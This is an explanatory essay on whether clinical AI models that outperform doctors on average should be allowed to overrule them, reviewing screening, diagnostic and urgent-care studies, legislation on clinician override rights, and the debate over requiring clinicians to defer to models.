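# Should an AI model that is better than doctors on average be allowed to overrule them?

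## What a clinical model decides and what overriding means

Clinical AI models learn from large numbers of past cases to judge something about a new patient, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. Hospitals and screening programmes use them alongside doctors, nurses and other clinicians, who sometimes disagree with them. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) begins with a case in which a physician reads a patient's CT scan as normal but an AI system detects an abnormality. Somebody then has to decide whether the patient goes home or has more tests.

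This situation arises routinely in breast screening in Germany. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 260,739 women whose X-rays were read by at least one radiologist using a program called Vara MG. The radiologist first reads the images without the program's help. If she finds nothing but the program rates the images as highly suspicious, it shows an alert marking the suspicious region, and she has to accept or reject it. Radiologists saw this alert 2,233 times and accepted it 1,077 times. Of the women whose alerts they accepted, 204 had breast cancer.

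### Prediction, recommendation, decision

"The model found an abnormality" could mean several things, and it matters which.

A clinical model's output could be a prediction, such as a 7% chance that a shadow on a scan is cancer. A radiologist might accept that estimate and still call the scan normal because she thinks 7% is too low to justify a biopsy. She would then be disagreeing with the model only about how much risk should count.

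A model that makes a recommendation goes further and proposes what to do. Pozzi and colleagues give an invented example of this too. A 75-year-old has a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding from the gut. Nobody disputes the diagnosis. The model recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor would rather give no drug and watch closely, partly because the patient is stable and afraid of bleeding again. Clinical guidelines do not settle which option is better. Pozzi and colleagues point out that accuracy is a less suitable measure for treatment advice than for a diagnosis, which researchers can check against what later turns out to be true. The doctor can therefore learn rather little from the model's record of correct diagnoses about whether this patient should take the drug.

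A model's output is a decision when it takes effect without a clinician's approval, as when the software closes a case or changes a dose. Vara MG tags more than half of all examinations as "normal", and in the German study radiologists read those images anyway. Eisemann and colleagues also modelled a hypothetical arrangement in which nobody reads them and the tag becomes the woman's final result. The program analyses the image the same way in both arrangements, but the tag is a decision only in the second, because people have agreed to stop checking it.

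The American Medical Association, which publishes the codes US doctors use to report their services, classifies software in a similar way. In its *CPT Appendix S*, software is "augmentative" if it gives a clinician something like a risk score to use, and "autonomous" if it interprets the findings itself and then recommends treatment or starts it.

### Errors and thresholds

A person or AI model reading a scan can make two kinds of error. A false positive, or false alarm, means finding an illness the patient doesn't have. A false negative, or miss, means failing to find an illness the patient has. Sensitivity, the share of ill patients identified as ill, measures how well the reader avoids misses. Specificity, the share of patients without the illness who are identified as not having it, measures how well the reader avoids false alarms.

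In a hypothetical group of 10,000 patients, 500 are ill, and the clinician assessing them has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

| | Clinician's verdict: ill | Clinician's verdict: not ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient is ill | 400 | 100 (misses) | 500 |
| Patient is not ill | 950 (false alarms) | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,350 | 8,650 | 10,000 |

The clinician finds 400 of the 500 ill patients but also wrongly calls 950 of the 9,500 healthy patients ill. So even with a specificity of 90%, fewer than a third of the patients this clinician calls ill are ill, because the group contains nineteen healthy people for every ill one.

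Both rates also depend on which patients a study counts as ill. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a Google model on the records of 115,973 women from five British screening services. Its sensitivity was 54% when they counted every cancer found within 39 months, and 91% when they counted only those the original screening had found. Readers therefore need to know which cancers a study counted to interpret its sensitivity figure.

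A model that gives probabilities needs a threshold, the predicted risk above which its output counts as positive, before it can classify anybody as ill. Lowering the threshold turns some misses into correct alarms but adds false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. A threshold of zero would flag all 10,000 patients in the invented group, with no misses and 9,500 false alarms. A threshold that no patient reaches would produce only 500 errors, fewer than half of the clinician's 1,050, but it would be useless because it would miss every ill patient. Ranking two readers therefore requires both counting their errors and deciding how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm, a number known as the harm ratio.

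People choose the threshold, and they can choose badly. In 2023, Kelly and colleagues ran the Google model at two London screening services without letting its output affect anyone's care. They had set the threshold from older data. At the first service, the model would have recalled 11.3% of women for further tests, compared with 3.8% for the first human reader. At the second, it would have recalled 12.3%, compared with 5.3%. After about two weeks, the researchers reviewed these figures and changed the threshold, and the model's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. If a woman's predicted risk lay between the old and new thresholds, the model would have flagged her images before the change but not after it. A clinician who rejects a flag like that may accept the model's risk estimate and disagree only with the people who chose the threshold.

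### Who overrides whom

To override is to replace another party's judgment with one's own. The *Right to Override Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill that has not become law, defines the term as "making a decision contrary to" a model's output. That covers a clinician overriding a model, but this report also needs a definition for the reverse. A model, or more exactly an institution using it, overrides a clinician when the model's output determines what happens to the patient even though the clinician judged otherwise.

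In the German screening programme, clinicians overrode both alarms and all-clears from the AI program, but the program never overrode the clinicians. Radiologists rejected 1,156 of its alerts, at the risk of missing a cancer. In 8,032 examinations that it had tagged as normal, a radiologist was suspicious enough to send the images to a consensus conference, where several radiologists review them together. The main risk there was a false alarm. Eisemann and colleagues report that 1,905 of these women had further tests and 20 had cancer.

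Twenty cancers in 8,032 is about one in 400, a much lower rate than the 204 cancers found in 1,077 accepted alerts. However good the radiologists were, I would expect a large difference, because the program shows the alert only for images it rates as highly suspicious and the normal tag only for those it rates as highly unsuspicious. If the tag had been final, those 20 women would have left with a clean result. The rejected alerts are harder to judge. Rejecting one doesn't by itself lead to further tests, so a cancer would be found only if the other radiologist was suspicious, or later on.

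### Four degrees of authority

Clinical models can range from ones that clinicians may ignore to ones that they must obey. Four points along this range differ in what a clinician has to do to act against the model's output.

A model that only gives advice decides nothing. The clinician reads the output, gives it whatever weight she likes and has the final say, meaning the authority to decide what is done when she and the model disagree. Software at the lowest of the AMA scheme's three autonomous levels counts as advice, because its recommendations have no effect until a clinician implements them.

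A default takes effect unless the clinician refuses it, as at the AMA's two higher levels. At Level II the software must give clinicians a reasonable opportunity to stop an action before it happens, for example by sending an alert. At Level III it starts the treatment by itself and continues unless a clinician steps in. Neither level requires the clinician to explain a refusal, but a hospital could add that requirement. A default that clinicians may refuse only with reasons is much stronger than one they can dismiss with a click. The philosophers Bjerring and Busch, whom Pozzi and colleagues discuss, come close to this stronger kind. They allow that a practitioner's know-how may excuse her from following a superior model, but on Pozzi and colleagues' reading she must then justify the departure. She still has the final say, but using it takes time and effort, which on a busy ward may be enough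 to change what she does.

Alternatively, a disagreement can trigger another person's review. Kempt and Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement", under which a second physician must give an opinion if an autonomous diagnostic system contradicts the physician in charge. The model cannot decide the outcome, but the first physician cannot proceed without the second opinion. Pozzi and colleagues object that, when the dispute is about treatment, a patient with a clot in the lung may not have time to wait, and the second doctor may prefer a third treatment, which would add to the disagreement. Both objections seem right for emergencies. They are much weaker for screening, where the German programme already sends every case that one radiologist finds suspicious to a conference.

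A clinician is not permitted to act against a binding verdict. Even the AMA's Level III is not binding in this sense, because a clinician can always intervene. Autonomous clinical AI is a system whose output takes effect without a clinician's approval. This differs from a binding verdict because the system may work where there is no clinician to overrule.

A model has the authority to overrule doctors only if an institution grants it. A hospital can do this through staff rules or software that blocks any order except the model's. An insurer can get much the same result by refusing to pay for care that its software classes as unnecessary. A regulator can make following the model a condition of practising, or license a model to treat patients on its own.

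The Cicero Institute, a US policy group, has already drafted a model bill for that last possibility. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes the bill, under which a state would license companies to provide care through AI. The most independent systems could diagnose and prescribe with no human supervising each case. A company would get a full licence once its system performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". Idaho and Iowa considered earlier versions in 2026 and passed neither. Such a licence would allow autonomous clinical AI, but it would not by itself oblige doctors elsewhere to follow the system's verdicts.

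In California, by contrast, only a licensed natural person may practise medicine, as the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) explains. The governor signed the bill it analyses, AB 1979, in September 2026. The bill bars health facilities from letting AI perform on its own any clinical function that the law reserves for licensed professionals. Facilities must also take reasonable steps to ensure that these professionals can still exercise independent judgment when a model's output informs care. A hospital probably could not comply with that and also make a model's diagnosis binding on its doctors.

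### Whether to defer, and whether anyone may compel it

People who argue about models overruling doctors are often answering different questions. Some are asking whether a clinician should defer to the model, meaning act on its output even when she disagrees, and others are asking whether anyone may compel her to. A clinician can be wrong not to defer even if nobody has the right to compel her, just as a patient can be foolish to refuse an operation that nobody has the right to force on them.

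Bjerring and Busch address the first question. They write that a practitioner who honours her obligation to believe what the evidence best supports "will align her medical verdict with that of the superior AI system". This makes them uneasy because they think it would violate central tenets of patient-centred medicine. Their claim is about what a good clinician would conclude, and it doesn't give a hospital any power over her. The guidelines that Pozzi and colleagues set against this view mostly concern the second question. The European Union's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and the World Health Organization also wants clinicians to be able to override a system's decisions. Pozzi and colleagues complain that such rules don't specify when a clinician should override a model, and the rules do give her little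 guidance on that. But they set clear enough limits on what an institution may impose.

So one can consistently believe that clinicians should nearly always defer to a particular model and that no one should have the power to make them. A hospital could also consistently require all its staff to follow one model, so that patients are treated equally, while admitting that its best radiologist would do better alone. Evidence that the model makes fewer errors is directly relevant to whether clinicians should defer to it. But that evidence isn't enough to decide whether they should be required to, which also depends on whether they can tell when the model is wrong and who is responsible for the harm when they have no choice.

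Clinicians can also be compelled to follow a model when the rules leave them the final say. When Senator Ed Markey introduced the Right to Override Act, he spoke of nurses who cannot override the recommendations of clinical software without permission, according to the news site MeriTalk. Others may have permission but fear losing their jobs if they use it. A second California bill, AB 2575, addressed that fear. It would have let workers in direct patient care override a model's output and forbidden hospitals to act against them for it, even if a patient was harmed, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*. The association opposed the bill, and hospitals may understandably want to keep the power to discipline a clinician whose override injured someone. The governor vetoed it, objecting that it would leave the state's Labor Commissioner to rule on clinical standards,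 which are outside that office's expertise.

In the essay *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), Azra Bihorac considers the veto together with the signing of AB 1979. Bihorac observes that California now requires judgment to stay with the clinician, but that the new protections for clinicians who use it against a system their employer has bought did not become law. The federal bill would provide these protections nationally by barring employers, including health insurers, from dismissing or demoting a clinician, or giving her a worse schedule or a bad performance review, for a proper override.

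## What "better than doctors on average" means and how far it has been shown

Psychologists were comparing experts with statistical formulas long before clinical AI models existed. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies in which a formula and a trained professional had predicted the same thing, such as whether a prisoner would break parole or whether a patient would recover from psychosis. In all but one, the formula did at least as well as the professional. Many of the formulas did little more than add up points for a few facts about the person.

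In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 comparisons between clinicians' predictions and mechanical ones, meaning those made by a fixed procedure that always turns the same data into the same answer. Mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average, but in many studies the two were about equally accurate. Depending on the analysis, mechanical predictions were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, and clinicians' predictions in 6% to 16%. Experienced clinicians were still less accurate on average. Clinicians did worse relative to the mechanical predictions when the data included an interview.

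The few studies in which clinicians outperformed a formula matter for deciding when a doctor should resist a model. The lowest count is eight. Grove and Meehl looked for a pattern in 1996 and found that the eight were not concentrated in one subject or profession. They attributed the results to chance and to clinicians having information that the formula lacked. If they were right, these clinicians had more facts than the formula but were no better at combining them.

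Simple formulas have a weaker record in diagnosis, where studies have rarely found them to be better than doctors' own judgment. Often the formulas and the doctors seem to have used different thresholds, so one missed fewer patients and the other raised fewer false alarms.

All of these are claims that a model is better than clinicians on average, meaning that it makes fewer errors or causes less harm over a whole defined group of cases. Each claim is specific to its group, so a model could be better than doctors across all emergency department patients but worse for those over eighty. It could also do better than generalists but worse than specialists, or do better only because the researchers didn't let the doctors use textbooks.

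### Which doctors, and with what help

Microsoft's MAI-DxO is a program that has a language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, one picks tests, one looks for contrary evidence, one objects to wasteful spending and one checks the panel's work. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark that Microsoft built for it from 304 cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

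Each case opens with a description of two or three sentences, such as one of a 52-year-old man with a fever and failing lungs. The doctor or program then asks questions and orders tests before committing to a single diagnosis. A second language model answers from the full case file. If the real patient never had the test ordered, this model invents a plausible result, because in early trials the reply "not available" revealed that the test was unlikely to lead to the diagnosis. A third model scores the diagnosis from 1 to 5. A 4 or 5 counts as correct, on the reasoning that the patient's treatment would be much the same as with the right diagnosis.

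Using language models to run and mark the exam could favour a language model sitting it, so Nori and colleagues had physicians review 508 of the answers from the case file. The physicians objected to eight, none of which revealed the diagnosis. The marking also looks sound, because Microsoft's own physicians re-marked 112 diagnoses and disagreed with the automatic marker about five, four of which they thought it had marked too harshly.

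The conditions for the doctors were a bigger problem. In the 2025 preprint, doctors with a median of 12 years' experience got 20% of the cases right and MAI-DxO got 80%. Its estimated cost per case was also lower, at $2,397 against $2,963, so its accuracy didn't come from ordering every test available. But according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), the doctors had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet, which few doctors would go without when faced with a baffling patient.

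*Science* published a later version of the study, with a fairer comparison, in October 2026. 박 (2026) reported the results for the Korean news site iNews24 in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. MAI-DxO got 83% of the journal cases right. Doctors without reference materials got 22%, and doctors who could use textbooks and search the web got 36%. If the two groups of doctors were otherwise alike, the lack of reference materials accounted for almost a quarter of the 61-point gap between MAI-DxO and the first group.

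The remaining 47-point difference is still very large, and it shows that MAI-DxO beats a generalist working alone on these cases. 박 also reports an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that in a real hospital, specialists or a team would handle patients this difficult. The study didn't measure how such a team would have done.

The patients are unusual too. A medical journal publishes a case because doctors can learn from it, and each of these cases ends in a diagnosis. The test therefore can't show how often MAI-DxO would diagnose an illness in somebody who has none. Microsoft partly addressed the rarity of the cases by testing a second, more typical set from American emergency admissions. MAI-DxO got 80% of those right and doctors got 47%. The gap narrowed to 33 points, as expected when more patients have conditions that generalists often see. All of this was simulated and did not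 establish what would happen to patients (EconoTimes, *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, 2026). Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

The supplementary tables of *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, give the results of three Google studies of AMIE, a language model adapted for medical conversations. Actors played patients and exchanged typed messages with either AMIE or a primary care doctor, and having to type put the doctors at a disadvantage. In the first study, which used 159 scenarios and 20 doctors, AMIE put the correct diagnosis first in 78% of scenarios and the doctors did so in 66%. In the second, the actors could also send skin photographs, heart tracings and documents, and the correct diagnosis was among AMIE's top three in 80% of cases, against 68% for the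 doctors. The third followed 100 invented patients over several visits. Assessors judged AMIE's plan for the first visit appropriate in 95% of cases and the doctors' plan in 72%.

The physicians who assessed the first study also preferred AMIE's interviewing. According to Medical Economics, 97% of AMIE's ratings for drawing out the patient's complaint were favourable, compared with 50% of the doctors'. But primary care doctors normally talk to their patients, look at them and examine them. Typed chat was unfamiliar to the doctors in all three studies, while it is the usual medium for a language model. The AMIE results are therefore good evidence about text-based telehealth, but much weaker evidence about in-person care.

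### Real patients on paper

Real records contain the gaps and irrelevant details that an editor would remove from a published case. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, drew 76 patients at random from the emergency department at Beth Israel Deaconess. OpenAI's model o1 and two senior physicians listed the likely diagnoses from the written record at three points in each patient's care: triage on arrival, assessment by an emergency physician, and admission to a ward or intensive care. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who or what had written them. When asked to guess whether a list came from a doctor or the model, one answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%.

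The table gives the patients for whom each list contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

| Moment | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 51 of 76 (67.1%) | 42 (55.3%) | 38 (50.0%) |
| Emergency physician's assessment | 55 (72.4%) | 47 (61.8%) | 40 (52.6%) |
| Admission | 62 (81.6%) | 60 (78.9%) | 53 (69.7%) |

At triage, o1 was right about nine more patients than the better physician. By admission its lead was two patients, and Brodeur and colleagues found significant differences only at the first two moments. The model's lead was largest at triage, when the least information was available. At admission the two physicians were seven patients apart, a wider gap than the one between o1 and the better physician. Because this is a single study with only two doctors, "better than doctors" depends a good deal on which doctors took part.

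Both sides worked only from text. A doctor at the bedside can also hear how distressed a patient is and look at the scans, and Brodeur and colleagues say existing models are more limited with this kind of information. They add that emergency department decisions are often about who needs attention first and where each patient should go. A doctor can get those right without knowing the exact diagnosis.

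A separate experiment in the same paper bears more directly on safety. Using teaching cases, the researchers counted how many of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss appeared on each list. An early version of o1 included a median of 92% of them, which was not significantly better than senior physicians, trainees or the older model GPT-4. The model gave only 18 responses, so the experiment could have missed a real difference. Still, missing these diagnoses does the most harm, and better performance across all diagnoses doesn't establish that a model is better at catching them.

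Brodeur and colleagues first posted the work in 2024 as *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*. The title in *Science* no longer includes "superhuman", which is sensible. The figures could still understate what models can do now, since OpenAI has replaced o1 and Brodeur and colleagues expect newer models to perform at least as well.

Ferber and colleagues reached a similar result in a 2026 study in *Nature*, which *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* also summarises. They let AI systems request information from a closed copy of a hospital's records. On 311 emergency cases, the AI was right 87.8% of the time and ten physicians were right 78.1% of the time. But the cases covered only eight diagnoses, and a program generated the patients' side of the conversation from discharge summaries written by people who already knew the outcome.

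### The visits that a system leaves out

*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI system's suggestions with physicians' final decisions in 461 real visits to a virtual urgent care clinic run by the Cedars-Sinai hospital group and the company K Health. Patients first answer about 25 questions in a chat. K Health's system combines their answers with their medical records and suggests a diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals. A physician then sees the patient by video and decides what to do.

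Experienced physicians rated the system's suggestions optimal in 77.1% of visits and the treating physicians' decisions optimal in 67.1%. They rated 2.8% of the suggestions and 4.6% of the decisions as potentially harmful, though the margins of error for those two figures overlap. The system and the treating physicians scored the same in about two-thirds of visits, the system scored higher in 20.8%, and the physicians scored higher in 11.3%.

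These 461 visits are fewer than half of the 1,023 visits adults with acute symptoms made to the clinic in the period. Zeltzer and colleagues had decided in advance to study only respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye and dental symptoms, for which earlier work had shown the system to be accurate. That left 733 visits, of which 639 had complete records. The system withheld its recommendations in 133 of these, about a fifth. It is designed to do so when the patient's chance of needing an emergency department is neither high nor low, and it then suggests only that the physician consider sending the patient there.

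Arman Shahriar, a physician at the University of Chicago, objects in *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* that the system gave no answer in a fifth of cases, even though the researchers had picked the simplest complaints in the simplest setting. A physician's own record has to include the patients she is uncertain about.

Given this objection, the finding on optimal advice is fairly robust, but the finding on potential harm is much more fragile. If physicians had made optimal decisions in 67.1% of the 133 missing visits, the same rate as in the others, the system could have kept its overall lead by giving optimal advice in only a third of them. The difference in potential harm, 4.6% against 2.8%, is about nine visits out of 461. It would have disappeared if the system had made nine more harmful suggestions than the physicians in the missing visits, where patients might or might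 not have needed an emergency department.

The average also hides large differences between complaints. For urinary symptoms, the raters preferred the system's advice in 40.8% of visits and the physicians' in 9.2%. For respiratory symptoms the figures were 15.9% and 11.7%, and for vaginal symptoms the two sides tied at 14.4%. Urinary complaints made up a fifth of the visits but accounted for nearly two-thirds of the system's net advantage. The system was better than physicians overall in this sample of virtual urgent care visits, but a patient with a cough can infer little from that result.

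The raters are another weak point. They were employees of K Health, which paid for the study, and they knew which advice came from the system. In 114 of the 199 visits where the system and the physician disagreed, the first two raters differed enough that the researchers brought in a third. But some features of the study may have worked against the system. It gave its advice before the video visit, so it lacked anything the patient revealed later. Physicians could see that advice if they scrolled down, though nobody knows how often they did. Any who followed good suggestions would have narrowed the gap.

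The raters' reasons show what "better" meant here. They marked physicians down for omitting tests, departing from guidelines and overlooking warning signs such as eye pain in a contact lens wearer. They marked the system down for sending people to emergency departments unnecessarily and for missing facts that came out only on video. The definition of "optimal" included following clinical guidelines, which gives an advantage to a system built partly from them. That advantage is fair as long as patients do better when clinicians follow the guidelines.

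### Why a better process may not produce a better outcome

People who study health care quality distinguish process measures from outcome measures. Process measures record what clinicians did, such as whether they made the right diagnosis or ordered the recommended test, while outcome measures record what happened to the patient. Nearly all the results above are process measures.

The physician Sumant Ranji thinks this should make people cautious. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"* is his response to a *JAMA* essay by Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues, who predict that AI alone may soon provide better care than doctors. He draws on decades of efforts to improve hospitals by measuring them. Some processes turned out to be closely linked to patients' health, but hospitals widely adopted others on weak evidence. The measures also often left out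 trust, communication and unintended harm.

His example is a randomised trial, published in *Nature Medicine*, of a language model that advised clinicians in Kenyan primary care clinics. With the model's help, clinicians wrote better records of their diagnoses and treatment plans. The model had no effect on treatment failure, the outcome the trial was mainly designed to measure.

A better process can fail to help the patient. The illness may get better whatever the clinician does, or the patient may not be able to afford the right drug. The process may also cause harm, even when the model's diagnostic score is perfect. Peter Brodeur, in Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026), warns that a model could name the correct diagnosis but also propose unnecessary tests that expose the patient to harm.

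There is direct evidence that a more accurate model is not necessarily a safer one. Wu and colleagues built a test called NOHARM from 100 real cases in which primary care doctors had consulted specialists, and ran 31 language models on it. According to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, the models' recommendations had the potential for severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases. Scores on other medical and general AI tests only moderately predicted which models were safer. These results don't show that doctors would have done less harm, but they do mean that a hospital can't judge a model's safety from its diagnostic score alone.

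A defender of the diagnostic studies can reply that treatment failure is a very insensitive measure of how well clinicians choose treatments. In a hypothetical clinic with 10,000 visits, the clinician chooses the wrong treatment in 1,000. Most of these patients have minor illnesses, so only 50 of them (5%) fail to recover because of the mistake. Another 300 patients fail to recover for reasons no clinician could have changed. A model that halved the number of wrong treatments would prevent 25 failures, reducing the total from 350 to 325.

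So a 50% fall in errors would appear as a 7% fall in treatment failures, from 3.5% of patients to 3.25%. In a trial with 10,000 patients in each group, chance alone would typically move the difference between the groups by about a quarter of a percentage point, which is as large as the effect itself. The researchers would probably report that the model made no difference, even though it had prevented 25 treatment failures per 10,000 patients. These numbers are invented and don't describe the Kenyan clinics, but they show why failing to detect an effect is weak evidence against a model when most patients recover anyway.

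The Kenyan trial also tested clinicians who had a model to advise them. They could ignore its advice, so the result is weak evidence of what would have happened if they had always followed it. Doctors' reputation also rests largely on process. Medical schools and licensing boards test whether candidates reach the right diagnosis, and rarely compare how long their patients live. It's hard to see why a diagnostic score should be evidence of a doctor's ability but not of a model's.

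This reply seems right about diagnosis. Treating a patient well usually requires knowing what is wrong with her, and a reader who correctly finds more illnesses at the same rate of false alarms has a real advantage, even if a trial is too small to detect it. The reply is less convincing about longer chains of decisions, such as whether to test, admit or treat. A model can score well on these for being thorough even when the extra care harms the patient, and only measuring patient outcomes would reveal the harm. Ranji's demand for trials that measure outcomes is reasonable for any system that will make such decisions by itself.

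For some tasks, the process is closely tied to the outcome. In a 2023 randomised trial described in Medical Economics, people with type 2 diabetes who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached their optimal dose in a median of 15 days, while patients whose doctors adjusted the dose took more than 56. The right dose depends on the patient's blood sugar, which patients can measure at home, so a system that scores well on this task is unlikely to treat them badly.

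### Which claims have good support

There is strong evidence that fixed formulas predict behaviour and the course of illness at least as well as experts given the same facts. There is also strong evidence that recent language models, working from written information, name the right diagnosis more often than generalist doctors working alone. Separate teams have found this with different models, doctors and cases, using real emergency records as well as journal cases. The size of the advantage is much less certain. It ranges from about 3 percentage points (two patients in 76) to 47, depending on the cases, the doctors and what the doctors could look up.

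Moderate evidence suggests that an AI system gives better advice than physicians on common complaints in virtual urgent care, with the strongest evidence for urinary symptoms. This evidence comes from real visits, but only at one clinic, and the raters knew whose advice they were judging. AMIE has shown a large advantage in taking a history and planning treatment, but so far only with actors as patients. The evidence for adjusting insulin includes a randomised trial with real patients, but it covers only that narrow task.

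None of these studies shows that a model is better than the relevant specialist or a hospital team, or better at work that depends on examining the patient. Medical Economics mentions a few recent studies in which physicians still matched or beat AI, including on an intermittent heart rhythm disorder and on cases with atypical features. These comparisons also haven't shown that more patients recover when a general diagnostic model decides instead of the doctor.

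## The argument that following the better model does less harm

If a model causes less harm than clinicians over some group of patients, it may seem obvious that clinicians should do what it recommends. But that conclusion needs more than average superiority. The argument has four premises:

1. Over the relevant patients, the model's errors do less harm than the clinicians' errors.
2. Nothing that clinicians know at the bedside reliably marks the cases in which they are right and the model is wrong.
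3. Clinicians who are free to override the model will do so too often, or in the wrong cases.
4. One should choose the policy with the least expected harm.

So clinicians ought to defer to the model.

The expected harm of a policy is the sum of the harm of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. If a policy gives each of 10,000 patients a 1% chance of a missed cancer, its expected harm is 100 missed cancers, though nobody can say in advance which patients they will affect.

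A hospital with such a model can let clinicians decide without it, let them see its output and then decide, or have everyone follow it. Premise 1 counts against the first option. But clinicians who see the output might still do better than the model alone, by correcting some of its errors and otherwise accepting its verdicts. Premise 2, about what clinicians could know, and premise 3, about how they behave, are meant to rule this out.

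A clinician who accepts premises 1, 2 and 4 has a reason to defer to the model, whatever her colleagues do. The hospital needs premise 3 because it is making one rule for everybody. Suppose premise 2 is false, and a few facts at the bedside expose the model's mistakes. The hospital might still harm fewer patients by having everyone follow the model if its clinicians also override it in many cases where they have no such facts.

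So far the argument is only about what clinicians ought to do. To show that a hospital, insurer or regulator may compel them, it needs another premise:

5. Taking away the clinicians' final say does no other serious wrong.

Without it, someone could accept that compulsion would prevent harm and still object that it wrongs the clinician, who would have to act against her own judgment, or the patient, who may have agreed to be treated by a doctor, not a hospital's software. Premise 3 explains why people who accept the first four premises are often drawn to compulsion anyway. If clinicians override the model too often even when they know it is better, advising them to defer won't achieve much.

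### Who makes the argument

The best-known recent version of this argument is *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion essay that the medical journal *JAMA* published in August 2026. Its authors are Ezekiel Emanuel, a physician who once advised the White House on health policy; his colleague Abe Baker-Butler; the entrepreneur Neal Khosla; and Khosla's father Vinod, a venture capitalist. They contend that language models already rival or outperform physicians at five tasks: getting relevant facts from a patient, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect AI working alone to be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030.

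Many doctors were angered by the further claim that a physician who checks the AI's work is likely to make it worse. In Southwick's interview *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026), Emanuel gives the example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. It would make ten errors in 10,000 cases. A physician who wrongly overrode just one in 500 of its correct verdicts would add about 20 errors, so patients would be worse off even if she caught all ten of the model's. But if the model were right only 90% of the time, it would make 1,000 errors. The same physician would add 18, so patients would be better off if she caught at least 19 of the model's.

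Emanuel's reasoning is therefore much stronger for a nearly perfect model than for one that is merely better than doctors. Microsoft's MAI-DxO got 83% of the journal cases right in the version of the study that *Science* published, so a good physician could still correct many errors, provided that she can tell which answers are wrong.

To show that physicians can't do this well enough, the four authors cite a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. According to Medical Economics, adding a person made the results worse when the AI was already better than people. They also point to chess, where by 2017 programs alone had surpassed the best teams of humans and programs. Chess is an imperfect comparison because both players see the whole board, while a doctor may know things about a patient that nobody has entered in the record. But the experiments are a good reason to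 doubt that human review always makes care safer. Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026) raises the same doubt and advises medical practices that are buying AI tools not to assume that today's mandatory physician sign-off is permanent.

The essay mainly argues against requiring a physician to supervise the AI, which is a separate question from who decides when the two disagree. Khosla Ventures' *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, by Vinod Khosla and a co-author, addresses that second question more directly. It rejects the medical societies' position that doctors must always have final say, and calls for experiments with AI in control. An experiment would be easier to justify than a general rule, since it could test premises 1 and 3 and the hospital could stop it if patients did badly.

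Emanuel and Baker-Butler come closest to discussing premise 5 in a reply to the physician Robert Wachter, which appears in his *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026). Wachter thinks they undervalue what doctors do besides diagnosing and choosing treatments. They ask whether these contributions would outweigh the accuracy lost by keeping physicians involved. In asking this, they treat everything a physician offers as a benefit to weigh against errors. Someone who thinks patients have a right to a human decision would not accept that that right can be weighed in this way.

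Two of the four authors stand to gain financially if health systems take their advice. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* adds that Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with healthcare holdings. It also criticizes *JAMA*'s press release for calling the opinion piece a "peer-reviewed study". The oncologist Vinay Prasad replies that most essays in *JAMA* come from people who profit from what they recommend. He would welcome a rebuttal from someone without such interests, as long as the journal applied the same rule to drugs and devices. He also thinks it entirely possible that doctors who override AI could make outcomes worse.

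These interests are a good reason to check which studies the authors chose and how they interpreted them, which matters for premises 1 and 3. The interests don't affect whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Psychologists also made similar arguments decades before there were medical chatbots to invest in.

By 1989, nearly a hundred studies had compared experts with statistical formulas. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, published that year, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl attributed the formulas' success partly to consistency. A formula always gives the same answer to the same facts, while a clinician's answer can change when she is tired or has just seen a memorable case. Clinicians also often never learn whether they were right, so they can't easily find out which signs to trust. When they were free to override a formula, they found too many exceptions, and their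 wrong changes outnumbered their right ones. Dawes, Faust and Meehl thought that clinicians might gain an advantage by overriding formulas more sparingly, but that nobody had studied this adequately. Their evidence was about how clinicians had behaved, so it leaves open whether training could help them do better.

The philosophers Bishop and Trout write that experts should sometimes "hand their caseload over to a simple formula" and accept its result, even if a clever eight-year-old could do the sums.

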